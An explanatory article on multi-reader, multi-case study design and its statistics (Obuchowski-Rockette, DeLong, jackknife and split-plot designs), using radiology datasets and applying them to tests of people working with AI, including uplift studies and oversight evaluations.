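# Multi-reader, multi-case studies and the measurement of human and AI performance before deployment

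## Why a test of people using AI must sample both people and cases

In a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, several people judge the same set of cases, usually once with an aid and once without it. Researchers then estimate how far the result would hold for other people and cases. The design comes from radiology, where researchers use it to compare ways of producing and reading medical images. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends it for testing software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Developers of general-purpose AI have a similar problem, because they want to know what people will be able to do with a model before they release it, but they can test it with only some people and some tasks.

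Suppose a hospital is considering buying software that marks possible tumours on mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). Five of its radiologists read 100 old mammograms without the software and, some weeks later, read the same 100 with it. On average, each radiologist gets four more right with the software. But the hospital's other radiologists would also use the software, and all of them would be reading new mammograms. If the five radiologists were unusually good at using software, or the 100 mammograms happened to contain many tumours of the kind that the software marks well, the hospital would get a smaller gain than the test showed.

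### The AI alone, the person alone, and the person with the AI

The hospital could measure how well the software does alone, how well a radiologist does alone, and how well a radiologist does with the software. The software's score is the easiest to get because it requires only stored images and no radiologist's time. But measuring the software and the radiologist separately may not show how well they would do together.

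A simple example shows why that inference fails. Suppose that a radiologist is right on 70 of 100 cases and the software on 80, and that they never err on the same case, so they disagree on 50. A radiologist who always knew when to trust the software would get all 100 right, and one who chose the wrong answer in every disagreement would get 50 right. According to the FDA's guidance on such studies, *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), a clinician's performance may also depend on when the software's marks appear, what they look like and how many there are.

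People using a language model can perform much worse than the model does alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and what to do next. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used their usual sources at home, mostly internet search. When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than those participants.

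The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the participant's first message left out necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, usually among wrong suggestions, and many participants then left it out of their final answer. These models are well behind current ones, so the percentages are dated. But a better model given the same incomplete message would still lack the missing symptoms unless it prompted the participant for them.

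Other people can do far better with a language model on other cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those who used a language model picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those who didn't. Medical students may know which symptoms to report and which suggestions to believe, but the two trials differ in too many ways to tell whether this explains their different results.

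The broadest evidence comes from *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to collect results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, a person with AI beat the person alone by 0.53 standard deviations, a result known as augmentation. A stricter standard, complementarity, requires the pair to beat both the person alone and the AI alone. On average, the pair scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could be used to test complementarity, because most experiments never measured the AI alone.

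People improved most over their unaided performance on tasks where the AI was better than they were. On those tasks, adding a person is also most likely to make the result worse than the AI's alone. An earlier review of 106 experiments, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises, found that the pair typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, and better than either alone when the person was better. Results varied widely between experiments in both reviews, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular product.

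### How to score a reader

In an MRMC study, each person who judges is called a reader, and each item they judge is called a case. In a hospital, a case is usually one patient's scan, but in a test of AI it might be a laboratory problem or the transcript of an AI system's work. The reading condition is how the reader judges the case, such as with or without software.

Scoring requires a reference standard, the procedure that determines the true status of each case. For a suspected tumour, this might be a biopsy. For their reference standard, Bean and colleagues had three doctors agree on the right course of action for each scenario and four others list the relevant conditions.

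When the correct answer for each case is known, a reader's yes-or-no decisions give two measures of accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that the reader calls negative. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, sensitivity was the share of confirmed cancers for which the reader recommended calling the patient back, and specificity was the share of confirmed benign lesions for which the reader did not recommend it.

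Readers can easily raise either sensitivity or specificity by lowering the other. A radiologist who recalls every patient has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity. Software that only makes radiologists more cautious will therefore seem to find more cancers. To separate better judgement from a change in caution, researchers also ask readers to rate how suspicious each case looks, for instance from 0 to 100.

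Suppose a reader gives three positive cases the ratings 90, 70 and 40, and three negative cases the ratings 60, 40 and 10. If every rating of 65 or more counts as a "yes", sensitivity is two thirds and specificity is 100%. If the cutoff drops to 30, sensitivity rises to 100% and specificity falls to one third. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off across all cutoffs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and one minus specificity on the horizontal.

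The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, sums the curve up in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. Three positive and three negative cases make nine pairs:

| | Negative rated 60 | Negative rated 40 | Negative rated 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive rated 90** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Positive rated 70** | 1 | 1 | 1 |
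| **Positive rated 40** | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The total is 7.5 out of 9, so the AUC is about 0.83. A reader who guessed would average 0.5, and one who rated every positive case above every negative case would score 1. If software led this reader to raise the third positive case from 40 to 50, the total would become 8 and the AUC 0.89. The study's result is the average difference between its readers' AUCs with the software and without it.

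### Readers and cases as samples

The gain from AI help differs from reader to reader. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, examined 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. *External Validation of an Upgraded AI Model for Screening Ileocolic Intussusception* tested software that detects a bowel obstruction in children. With AI help, three radiologists' average specificity rose from 77.1% to 93%, but much of that rise came from one radiologist, who started at 55% and gained 37.6 points. A hospital that recruited three radiologists like the other two would have seen a much smaller effect.

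Cases also differ. In the trial with medical students, 85.3% of those with a language model solved the first case and none of the control group did. The average difference between the groups would have been very large if every case had been like that one, and smaller if none had been.

Whether this variation counts as uncertainty depends on what the researchers want to conclude. They treat readers or cases as random if these stand for a larger population, and as fixed if the conclusion concerns only those studied. Hillis and Schartz (2018) explain in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* that if both are random, the result generalises to similar readers and cases. If only the cases are random, it applies to new cases read by the same people. If only the readers are random, it applies to new readers of the same cases. They advise using at least four readers, and preferably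 more, in any study meant to generalise to both readers and cases.

In a fully crossed design, every reader judges every case in every reading condition. The uncertainty of the average gain then has three parts:

**variance of the average gain ≈ reader variance ÷ R + case variance ÷ C + remaining variance ÷ (R × C)**

Here R is the number of readers and C the number of cases. Variance measures spread, and its square root is the standard deviation. Reader variance measures how much the gain differs between readers, with each reader's gain averaged over all possible cases. Case variance measures how much the gain differs between cases, with each case's gain averaged over all possible readers. The remaining variance covers everything particular to one reader on one case. For example, a radiologist may have seen the same kind of rare tumour last month, or may judge the same image differently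 on a different day.

Each of these is a variance component. The formula is approximate because the AUC depends separately on the numbers of positive and negative cases. The full formula in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, which Gallas (2022) presents for the FDA, has seven terms that fall into the same three groups. The next section gives the full statistical model.

Suppose the gain at the hospital has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between radiologists, 20 between mammograms and 40 for the remainder. The variances are then 25, 400 and 1,600. Dividing them by the 5 radiologists, 100 mammograms and 500 pairs of readings gives 5, 4 and 3.2. The sum is 12.2, and its square root is a standard error of about 3.5 points. The hospital's measured gain of four points therefore has a 95% interval from about −3 to 11, and the software may well be useless. An analyst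 who treated the 500 pairs of readings as independent would have found a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval that just excludes zero.

If the hospital cares only about these five radiologists, it can treat them as fixed, which removes the first term and lowers the standard error to 2.7 points. The result is then valid for these five, but the manufacturer could not use it to promise other hospitals the same gain.

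Suppose the hospital recruits 500 radiologists instead of five. The first and third terms almost vanish, but the second stays at 4, so the standard error cannot fall below 2 points. All 500 radiologists read the same 100 mammograms. If those images happen to suit the software, they raise everyone's gain, and averaging over more people does not reduce that shared error. Only more mammograms can reduce it. Likewise, more mammograms cannot make up for having too few radiologists.

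The trial by Bean and colleagues had many people but few cases. It tested 1,298 participants on only ten scenarios, and each participant saw at most two. The main statistical tests compare groups of 600 responses, so the results are precise for those ten scenarios, but it is much less certain how well they would carry over to other illnesses.

### Two kinds of study for general-purpose AI

AI developers and governments use two kinds of study that raise these same questions. One is the uplift study, which measures how access to AI changes what people can do, compared with their usual tools. Researchers often give one group the AI and let the other use only the internet, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk. The developer has to decide whether a model would help people cause serious harm, and so whether to hold it back or add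 safeguards before release. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that OpenAI, for instance, has committed to tracking whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats. They recommend measuring the AI alone as well as people with and without it, to show whether participants contributed anything or merely passed on the model's output. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, nearly all of them randomised trials. The studies had a median of 110 participants.

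An oversight evaluation measures how well people, often with AI help, detect errors or misconduct in AI output. The readers are reviewers, and a case might be a piece of AI-written code that may contain a hidden flaw. The result helps determine whether a developer can count human review as a safeguard when releasing a model or letting it act with less supervision. Most of the people who do that reviewing will not have been in the study, and they will have to catch new flaws.

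## An MRI study of aortic dissection: separating reader variance from case variance

The hospital's calculation treated its three variances as known. In a real study, researchers have to estimate them from the same ratings that produce the result, often with only a few readers. Statisticians often use one small dataset from the early 1990s to explain how to do this.

Carolyn Van Dyke and colleagues presented an MRI study of thoracic aortic dissection at a radiology meeting in Chicago in 1993. In this condition, the inner wall of the body's main artery tears and blood forces the layers of the wall apart. They scanned 114 patients, 45 with a dissection and 69 without, using two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI): spin-echo MRI, which gives still images, and cine MRI, which gives a short film. Five radiologists read both sets of images for every patient and rated each from 1 (definitely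 no dissection) to 5 (definitely a dissection). This fully crossed design produced 1,140 ratings.

The study compares two kinds of image, both read without help from software. But the analysis needs only two reading conditions, so it can also compare readings of the same images with and without AI. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (2026), for instance, compared cardiologists reading with and without AI, and *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used the same statistical model.

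The manual for a free software package, by Smith and Hillis (2025), *MRMCaov for R User Guide*, gives each radiologist's AUC:

| Radiologist | Cine | Spin-echo | Gain from spin-echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.920 | 0.948 | 0.028 |
| 2 | 0.859 | 0.905 | 0.047 |
| 3 | 0.904 | 0.922 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.999 | 0.026 |
| 5 | 0.830 | 0.930 | 0.100 |
| **Average** | **0.897** | **0.941** | **0.044** |

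All five radiologists did better with spin-echo MRI, by 0.044 on average. Radiologist 5 accounted for nearly half of the total gain, and the other four improved by an average of 0.030.

The effect also depended on the patient. The second patient in the data file had no dissection. Radiologist 5 was certain of one on the cine images (a rating of 5) but thought it unlikely on the spin-echo images (a rating of 2). Radiologist 3's rating rose from 2 on cine to 4 on spin-echo. Spin-echo was better on average, but for this patient it made one radiologist's rating more accurate and the other's less accurate.

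### The Obuchowski-Rockette model

The usual way to handle several sources of variation is to fit a model to the individual observations, with one term for the reader and another for the case. That doesn't work directly here, because an AUC belongs to a reader and a whole set of cases. The University of Iowa makes this point in its announcement of a talk by the statistician Stephen Hillis: the outcome "is not indexed by case". In 1995 Obuchowski and Rockette therefore proposed modelling the readers' AUCs themselves and accounting for the cases through the errors:

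**AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ**

Here *i* is the reading condition, which the statistical papers call the test, and *j* is the reader. Variances of AUCs are tiny decimals, so it helps to count in points, with one point equal to 0.01 of AUC. The terms, with the estimates for this study, are:

- **μ** is the overall average, 91.9 points.
- **τᵢ** is the effect of the reading condition. Spin-echo is 2.2 points above the overall average and cine 2.2 below. This factor is fixed, because the question concerns only these two kinds of MRI.
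- **Rⱼ** is how much better or worse reader *j* does than other readers in both conditions. Its variance is 15.4 squared points, so readers differ in general skill by a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.
- **(τR)ᵢⱼ** is the reader's particular advantage or disadvantage in one condition. Its variance, σ²(TR), is 2.05.
- **εᵢⱼ** is the error that comes from having these cases and no others, and from the reader's own inconsistency when reading the same image on different days. Its variance, σ²(ε), is 7.92.

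Hillis and Schartz show that the variance of the readers' true gains, meaning the gains they would show over an unlimited number of cases, is twice σ²(TR). The standard deviation of the true gain is therefore about 2.0 points. With an average gain of 4.4 points, about 95% of radiologists would gain between 0.4 and 8.3 points from spin-echo MRI. But five readers are very few for estimating this range, a weakness that matters when researchers plan a larger study.

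All ten AUCs come from the same 114 patients, so their errors are related. If the sample happens to contain many obvious dissections, every AUC comes out too high. The model describes this with three covariances, which measure how far two errors rise and fall together:

| | Reader | Reading condition | Estimate (squared points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cov1** | same | different | 3.42 |
| **Cov2** | different | same | 3.40 |
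| **Cov3** | different | different | 2.36 |

Smith and Hillis's guide mislabels Cov2 as "same test, same reader"; Hillis and Schartz give the definition shown in the table. Cov2 is larger than Cov3 because two radiologists reading the same spin-echo image are both affected by its peculiarities, such as a blurred vessel wall, while two reading different kinds of image have only the patient in common.

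These estimates come from the DeLong method. It scores each positive case by the share of negative cases that the reader rated lower, and each negative case by the share of positive cases that the reader rated higher, counting ties as half. It then computes the error variance from how much these scores vary between cases, and the covariances from how closely one reader's scores track another reader's, or the same reader's in the other condition.

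### From the model to a p-value

A reader's gain is their spin-echo AUC minus their cine AUC. The subtraction cancels both μ and Rⱼ, so the largest variance in the model, the 15.4 for general skill, does not affect the comparison. This is a major advantage of having the same people read in both conditions.

The five gains share any error that comes from the choice of these 114 patients, so an analyst can't treat them as independent and run an ordinary paired t-test. That test would divide the variance of the gains, 11.02 squared points, by five to get 2.20 for the variance of the average. This leaves out any shared error, which doesn't affect the spread between the gains.

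The covariances do reveal it. For any two radiologists, the covariance of their gains has four parts. Comparing spin-echo with spin-echo adds Cov2, and so does comparing cine with cine. The two comparisons of one radiologist's spin-echo with the other's cine each subtract Cov3. The total is 2(Cov2 − Cov3), or 2.07. This shared part adds to the variance of the average in full, however many readers there are:

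**variance of the average gain = 11.02 ÷ 5 + 2.07 = 4.28**

The standard error of the gain is the square root of this variance, 0.0207, or 2.07 points (the match with the earlier number is a coincidence). The shared part makes up almost half of the variance, and the paired t-test would have left it out.

Statisticians usually present the same calculation as an F statistic, which is the squared average gain divided by its estimated variance. They multiply both by r/2, where r is the number of readers, and get:

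**F = MS(T) ÷ [MS(TR) + r(Cov2 − Cov3)]**

MS(T), the mean square for the test, is r/2 times the squared average gain, or 2.5 × 4.38² = 47.96. MS(TR), the mean square for the interaction of test and reader, is half the variance of the readers' gains, or 5.51. The denominator of F is MS(TR) plus r times the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3, or 5.51 + 5 × 1.04 = 10.69, so F is 4.48. If the estimate of Cov2 − Cov3 is negative, analysts replace it with zero.

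The p-value is the chance of an F at least this large if the two kinds of MRI were equally good. It depends on how precisely the analyst knows F's denominator, which statisticians express as degrees of freedom. About half of the denominator comes from the covariances, which the analyst estimates from 114 patients. Obuchowski and Rockette originally used r − 1 degrees of freedom, which is 4 here, as if the whole denominator came from the spread among the five readers.

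The original rule therefore made the test far too cautious. The online textbook chapter *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis* describes a simulation of 2,000 studies in which the two conditions were equally good. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference in about 100 of them, and the original test did so in none. Its author told Hillis about the problem, and Hillis suggested a different rule. For two reading conditions it is:

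**degrees of freedom = (r − 1) × [denominator of F ÷ MS(TR)]²**

In this study, the new rule gives 4 × (10.69 ÷ 5.51)², or about 15.1, denominator degrees of freedom. An F of 4.48 then has a p-value of 0.051, compared with about 0.10 under the original rule. With the new rule, the simulated studies produced false positives at the intended rate of 5%.

The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.0003 to 0.088, which is more useful to a doctor than knowing that the p-value is just above 0.05. Hillis and Schartz point out that if a difference of 0.08 would matter clinically, we cannot tell from this study whether the true difference is important or negligible.

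### One difference, four p-values

The same 1,140 ratings and the same difference of 0.044 can give very different p-values, depending on what the analyst wants to conclude:

| Readers | Cases | Standard error | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.0207 | 15.1 | 0.051 |
| Fixed | Random | 0.0187 | unlimited | 0.019 |
| Random | Fixed | 0.0148 | 4 | 0.042 |
| Random | Random, with different patients for each kind of MRI | 0.0302 | 68.4 | 0.151 |

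The first row, with **readers and cases random**, is the analysis described above, and the one a hospital choosing between scanners would normally need.

With **readers fixed**, the conclusion covers only these five radiologists. The variance σ²(TR) drops out, and the denominator becomes σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3), which is about 8.76. The p-value falls to 0.019. Smith and Hillis's software also tests each radiologist separately in this analysis, and only radiologist 5's gain is significant at the 5% level.

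With **cases fixed**, the conclusion covers other radiologists but only these 114 patients. The shared term r(Cov2 − Cov3) drops out of the denominator, leaving only MS(TR), and the analysis reduces to the paired t-test. Its standard error is the smallest in the table, but its p-value is higher than with readers fixed because the analyst has only five gains from which to estimate the uncertainty. With four degrees of freedom, a gain must be about 2.8 times its standard error to reach the 5% level, compared with about 2.0 in a very large sample.

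The last row is hypothetical. Smith and Hillis relabelled the patients as if **each kind of MRI had its own 114 patients**, without changing any rating. Errors in the cine and spin-echo AUCs would then be unrelated, so Cov1 and Cov3 become zero and the denominator grows to 5.51 + 5 × 3.46 = 22.79. The standard error rises by almost half, and the p-value rises to 0.151. In the real study, a patient with an unusually subtle dissection lowered both AUCs, so the effect on the difference between them largely cancelled out. With separate patients, several subtle dissections in one group would lower only that group's AUC and look like a fault of that kind of MRI.

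Hillis and Schartz note that it may be impossible to perform two tests on the same patient, for example if each involves a high dose of radiation. Comparing reading with and without software doesn't have that problem, since a radiologist can read a stored image, wait long enough to forget it, and read it again.

A researcher who chose among these analyses after seeing the results could report either a significant difference or none. Hillis and Schartz complain that authors often don't state which populations their conclusions cover. They recommend treating readers as fixed in studies with fewer than four readers, as a first step that larger studies can build on.

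### How many readers and how many cases

The model also lets researchers predict how precise a different study would be. The error variance and the covariances shrink in proportion as the number of cases grows, while σ²(TR) stays the same, because it describes readers' true gains. For c cases, the variance of the average gain is then:

**(2 ÷ r) × {σ²(TR) + (114 ÷ c) × [σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]}**

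Multiplying this out gives the three-part formula from the hospital example, with one part for readers, one for cases and a remainder. The figures in the next table come from putting the DeLong estimates into this formula and into Hillis's formula for the degrees of freedom. Neither Smith and Hillis nor Van Dyke and colleagues published these figures. The three parts are in squared points, and the last two columns are on the usual AUC scale.

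| Study | Readings | Reader part | Case part | Remainder | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 readers, 114 cases (as run) | 1,140 | 0.82 | 2.07 | 1.39 | 0.0207 | ± 0.044 |
| 20 readers, 114 cases | 4,560 | 0.20 | 2.07 | 0.35 | 0.0162 | ± 0.032 |
| 5 readers, 456 cases | 4,560 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.0130 | ± 0.030 |
| 10 readers, 228 cases | 4,560 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.35 | 0.0134 | ± 0.027 |

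Quadrupling the readers requires the same number of readings as quadrupling the cases and reduces the remainder equally. Adding readers also reduces the reader part, which was already small, while adding cases also reduces the case part, which was the largest. The standard error is therefore 0.0130 for the study with 456 cases and 0.0162 for the one with 20 readers.

With these 114 patients, adding readers could not bring the standard error below about 0.0144, because the case part of the variance, 2.07, would remain. The study with 456 cases has a standard error below that limit with the original five radiologists. With five radiologists, the standard error could not fall below about 0.0090, however many cases they read.

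However, comparing only the standard errors exaggerates the advantage of adding only cases. With five readers and 456 cases, more of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between readers, which the analyst has to estimate from five people. This lowers the degrees of freedom to about 8, which widens the interval. Doubling both readers and cases gives the narrowest interval of the three larger studies, even though its standard error is slightly higher than with five readers and 456 cases.

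The design that requires the fewest resources also depends on factors outside the formula. Adding a patient requires two more scans and a reliable diagnosis, whereas a new radiologist only needs time to read the existing scans. With 456 cases, each of the five radiologists would have to make 912 readings.

Hillis and Schartz used the same data to plan a study with an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05. With five readers, it would need 213 cases if both readers and cases were treated as random, 166 if only readers were random, and 126 if only cases were random. With eight readers and both treated as random, 134 cases would be enough. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would be too few. As the number of cases increases, the degrees of freedom fall towards 2, where a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction. Differences between the three readers alone keep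 the standard error near 0.012, so the interval can never be much narrower than ±0.05.

How much treating readers or cases as fixed reduces the required number of cases depends on the number of readers. The textbook chapter *Sample size estimation* plans for ten readers and a difference of 0.044. That design requires 163 cases with both factors random, 133 with readers fixed and 53 with cases fixed. Ignoring the differences between readers gave the largest reduction with five readers, but averaging over ten already removes much of that uncertainty, so ignoring the differences between cases reduces the number far more.

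All of these plans rest on an estimate of σ²(TR) from five readers. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum (2011), in *Power Estimation for Multireader ROC Methods*, fitted smooth ROC curves to each radiologist's ratings from the same study, and their estimate of σ²(TR) came out negative. A true variance can't be negative, so they tried zero. Five readers would then need 266 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05. When they assumed one squared point, about half the DeLong-based estimate, the number of cases rose to 330. For three readers, the same change raised it from 559 to 1,898. The number of cases needed with very few readers therefore depends heavily on σ²(TR), which a small pilot study estimates poorly.

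### Pseudovalues and pairs of cases

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz had proposed a different method in 1992, three years before Obuchowski and Rockette. They found a way to give each case its own contribution to a reader's AUC, so that an analyst could use ordinary analysis of variance after all. The analyst removes one case, recalculates the AUC and sees how much it changes, a procedure called the jackknife. The case's contribution, or pseudovalue, is:

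**pseudovalue = c × (AUC with all cases) − (c − 1) × (AUC without this case)**

In the ROC example, the reader rated the three positive cases 90, 70 and 40 and the three negative cases 60, 40 and 10, for an AUC of 0.83. Without the positive case rated 40, which the reader had placed below one negative case and level with another, the AUC would be 1. That case's pseudovalue is therefore 6 × 0.83 − 5 × 1 = 0. Without the positive case rated 90, the AUC would fall to 0.75, so that case's pseudovalue is 6 × 0.83 − 5 × 0.75 = 1.25. The better the reader ranked a case, the higher its pseudovalue. The average of all six pseudovalues is 0.83, the same as the AUC for the full set.

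In the Van Dyke data there are 1,140 pseudovalues, one for each rating. The analyst splits their variation into parts for the test, the reader, the case and all the combinations of these, and calculates:

**F = MS(T) ÷ [MS(TR) + MS(TC) − MS(TRC)]**

MS(TC) measures how much the difference between the two kinds of MRI varies from case to case. It also includes the noise of individual readings, so the analyst subtracts MS(TRC), which measures that noise. The result corresponds exactly to r(Cov2 − Cov3) in the Obuchowski-Rockette denominator. When Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum applied both methods to their fitted curves, each gave an F of 3.21, 16.065 degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.092. The mean squares from the pseudovalues were larger than those from the AUCs by a factor of 114, the number of cases, but this factor cancels out of F.

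The agreement is reassuring because pseudovalues violate the assumption of independent errors in ordinary analysis of variance. Each one depends on the ratings of all the other cases. According to the textbook chapter on the Obuchowski-Rockette method, Hillis accepts that the pseudovalue method works but considers its statistical foundations weak. Hillis and Berbaum's *Recent Developments in the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz (DBM) Procedure for Multireader ROC Study Analysis* also describes practical faults in the early version, which could produce AUC estimates outside the possible range and distorted its false positive rate by dropping terms from the model too readily. In a fully crossed study, the corrected method with Hillis's degrees of freedom is equivalent to the Obuchowski-Rockette method with jackknife covariances.

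Brandon Gallas's method starts from the pairs of cases that make up an AUC. Each radiologist in the Van Dyke study has 45 × 69 = 3,105 pairs of one positive and one negative patient, and each pair scores 1, ½ or 0. The average AUC for one kind of MRI is the average of the 15,525 scores from all five radiologists. An average over all such combinations is a U-statistic, and its variance has an exact formula.

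Any two scores may share a radiologist, a positive patient, a negative patient, or any mix of these, including none, which makes eight possible combinations. For each combination, the analyst averages the products of the two scores. Two scores that share nothing are independent, so their average product estimates the square of the true AUC. A higher average product in any of the other seven combinations shows that sharing a radiologist or a patient makes scores correlated. Weighting each combination by how often it occurs gives the variance of the average AUC and produces the seven terms in Gallas's formula. The same calculation on the differences between spin-echo and cine scores gives the variance of the gain.

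Smith and Hillis's software can use Gallas's approach to estimate the error variance and covariances in the Obuchowski-Rockette model. The choice of estimator hardly matters here with the empirical AUC, which is calculated by averaging over pairs of cases without fitting a curve. The p-value is 0.0512 with either the DeLong estimates or Gallas's, and Hillis and Schartz report 0.0517 with the jackknife.

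The choice matters more in other studies:

| Way of estimating the covariances | Design | Measure of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeLong | Fully crossed only | Empirical AUC only |
| Jackknife | Any | Any |
| Gallas's unbiased estimator | Any | Empirical AUC only |

Researchers comparing sensitivity, or AUCs from fitted curves, can therefore use the jackknife within this software. They have more options with the empirical AUC. Gallas's own analysis also works when some readings are missing or when readers see different cases, and the *iMRMC* package applies it to such designs. *A Marginal-Mean ANOVA Approach for Analyzing Multireader Multicase Radiological Imaging Data* (Hillis, 2014) later extended the Obuchowski-Rockette model from the fully crossed design to any balanced design, including those that divide the cases among readers.

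Gallas's method also helps with planning because it keeps positive and negative cases separate, so researchers can directly calculate the effect of changing the mix. The standard Obuchowski-Rockette calculation assumes that the new study keeps the old ratio, so the 213 cases that Hillis and Schartz recommend must include about 84 with a dissection. To avoid this restriction, Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum resampled the patients with a dissection to create ten artificial datasets with 69 patients of each kind. Assuming σ²(TR) is zero, a five-reader study with equal numbers of patients with and without a dissection would need 177 cases instead of 266. It would need fewer because dissections were scarcer in the original study, and adding more of them improves precision faster than adding patients in the old ratio.

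### What the methods assume

The Obuchowski-Rockette model assumes that every reader's AUC has the same error variance in both conditions. The Van Dyke data clearly violate this assumption. Radiologist 4 ranked the spin-echo images almost perfectly, and the standard error of that AUC is 0.0007. Radiologist 5's AUC with cine has a standard error of 0.042, about 58 times as large. An analyst who uses the averages of the error variances and covariances still gets the cases' contribution to the variance of the average gain right, because in a fully crossed study that contribution depends only on those averages. The model also assumes that readers' true gains follow a normal distribution, which nobody can check with five readers, one of whom gained at least twice as much as any of the others.

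Radiologist 4's near-perfect ratings cause more trouble for fitted curves. When Smith and Hillis fitted curves based on normal distributions, the software displayed a warning that there was too little information to fit radiologist 4's spin-echo curve and set that AUC to exactly 1. The average gain hardly changed, at 0.041, but the p-value rose to 0.131. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum used the other kind of fitted curve and got a p-value of 0.092.

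The result changes again when accuracy is measured by sensitivity. Counting ratings of 3 or more as a "yes", Smith and Hillis found a sensitivity of 82.2% with cine and 92.0% with spin-echo (p = 0.020). But sensitivity leaves out false alarms, so this comparison can't show whether readers judged better with spin-echo or were just more willing to say "yes". Researchers need to choose the measure of accuracy and decide which factors are random before they see the data.

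Statisticians check these methods on simulated studies with no true difference between the conditions, and count how often each method finds one. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, found that the usual simulations never tested identical conditions, because they gave both conditions the same average AUC but let them differ in other ways. The paper shows how to simulate conditions that are identical in every respect.

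Any analysis that treats readers and cases as random also assumes that those in the study represent the readers and cases to which its conclusion will apply. The formulas measure how much five radiologists differ from one another, but they can't show that all five are more experienced than the radiologists who will later read the scans. Nor can they show that a study included only patients whose diagnosis was easy to confirm. Hillis, Obuchowski and Berbaum therefore advise researchers to plan a new study from a pilot only if the two match in imaging methods, reader expertise and case selection.

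## A mammography trial with 36 readers: dividing cases among readers

Every radiologist in the MRI study read every patient's images, which becomes impractical as studies grow. In a split-plot design, researchers randomly divide the readers and the cases into blocks, and each block of readers judges only its own block of cases.

Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis (2012) use a mammography trial as their example in *Multi-reader ROC Studies with Split-plot Designs*. In it, 36 readers interpreted mammograms from 200 patients, half of whom had breast cancer, with and without detection software:

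| | Readers 1–9 | Readers 10–18 | Readers 19–27 | Readers 28–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patients 1–50** | with and without | – | – | – |
| **Patients 51–100** | – | with and without | – | – |
| **Patients 101–150** | – | – | with and without | – |
| **Patients 151–200** | – | – | – | with and without |

Each block had 25 patients with cancer and 25 without. Each reader made 100 readings, 50 with the software and 50 without, so the 36 readers made 3,600 in total. In a fully crossed study of the same readers and patients, each reader would have made 400 readings, for a total of 14,400.

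The average AUCs with and without the software differed by only 0.0076 (95% interval −0.0009 to 0.0161, p = 0.079). This interval rules out any difference much above 0.016, so for readers and patients like these, the software hardly changed accuracy as measured by AUC. The MRI study also narrowly missed significance, but its interval was much wider and left open whether the choice of MRI mattered.

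Researchers can also use the twelve empty cells to test other products. Obuchowski and colleagues show a layout in which four programs rotate through the blocks. Readers 1–9 use program 1 on the first 50 patients, program 4 on the next 50, program 3 on the next 50 and program 2 on the last 50. The other readers follow the same rotation from different starting points. This gives each program a trial with 36 readers and 200 patients, without adding patients. Each reader makes 400 readings, compared with 1,000 if everyone read every patient unaided and with all four programs.

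### Why blocks can make a study more precise

With 3,600 readings, the researchers could instead have had all 36 readers read the same 50 patients. If those patients happened to suit the software, all 36 measured gains would have been too high. In the actual trial, 50 such patients would have affected only the nine readers in their block. Readers in different blocks share no patients, so the choice of patients doesn't push the errors in their measured gains in the same direction.

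The covariances from the MRI section show how much this matters. According to the trial's estimates, one reader's gain has a variance of about 3.58 squared points, where a point is 0.01 of AUC. The gains of two readers in the same block have a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3), or 0.46. For two readers in different blocks, the covariance is zero. Each reader shares patients with eight others, so:

**variance of the average gain = (3.58 + 8 × 0.46) ÷ 36 = 0.20**

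If all 36 had read the same 50 patients, each would have shared them with 35 others:

**variance of the average gain = (3.58 + 35 × 0.46) ÷ 36 = 0.55**

The standard errors are 0.0045 and 0.0074. Both designs have the same readers and the same number of readings, but the split-plot design has four times as many patients. (The trial's reported standard error is slightly lower, at 0.0043, because its estimate of σ²(TR) was slightly negative. The calculation here replaces it with zero.)

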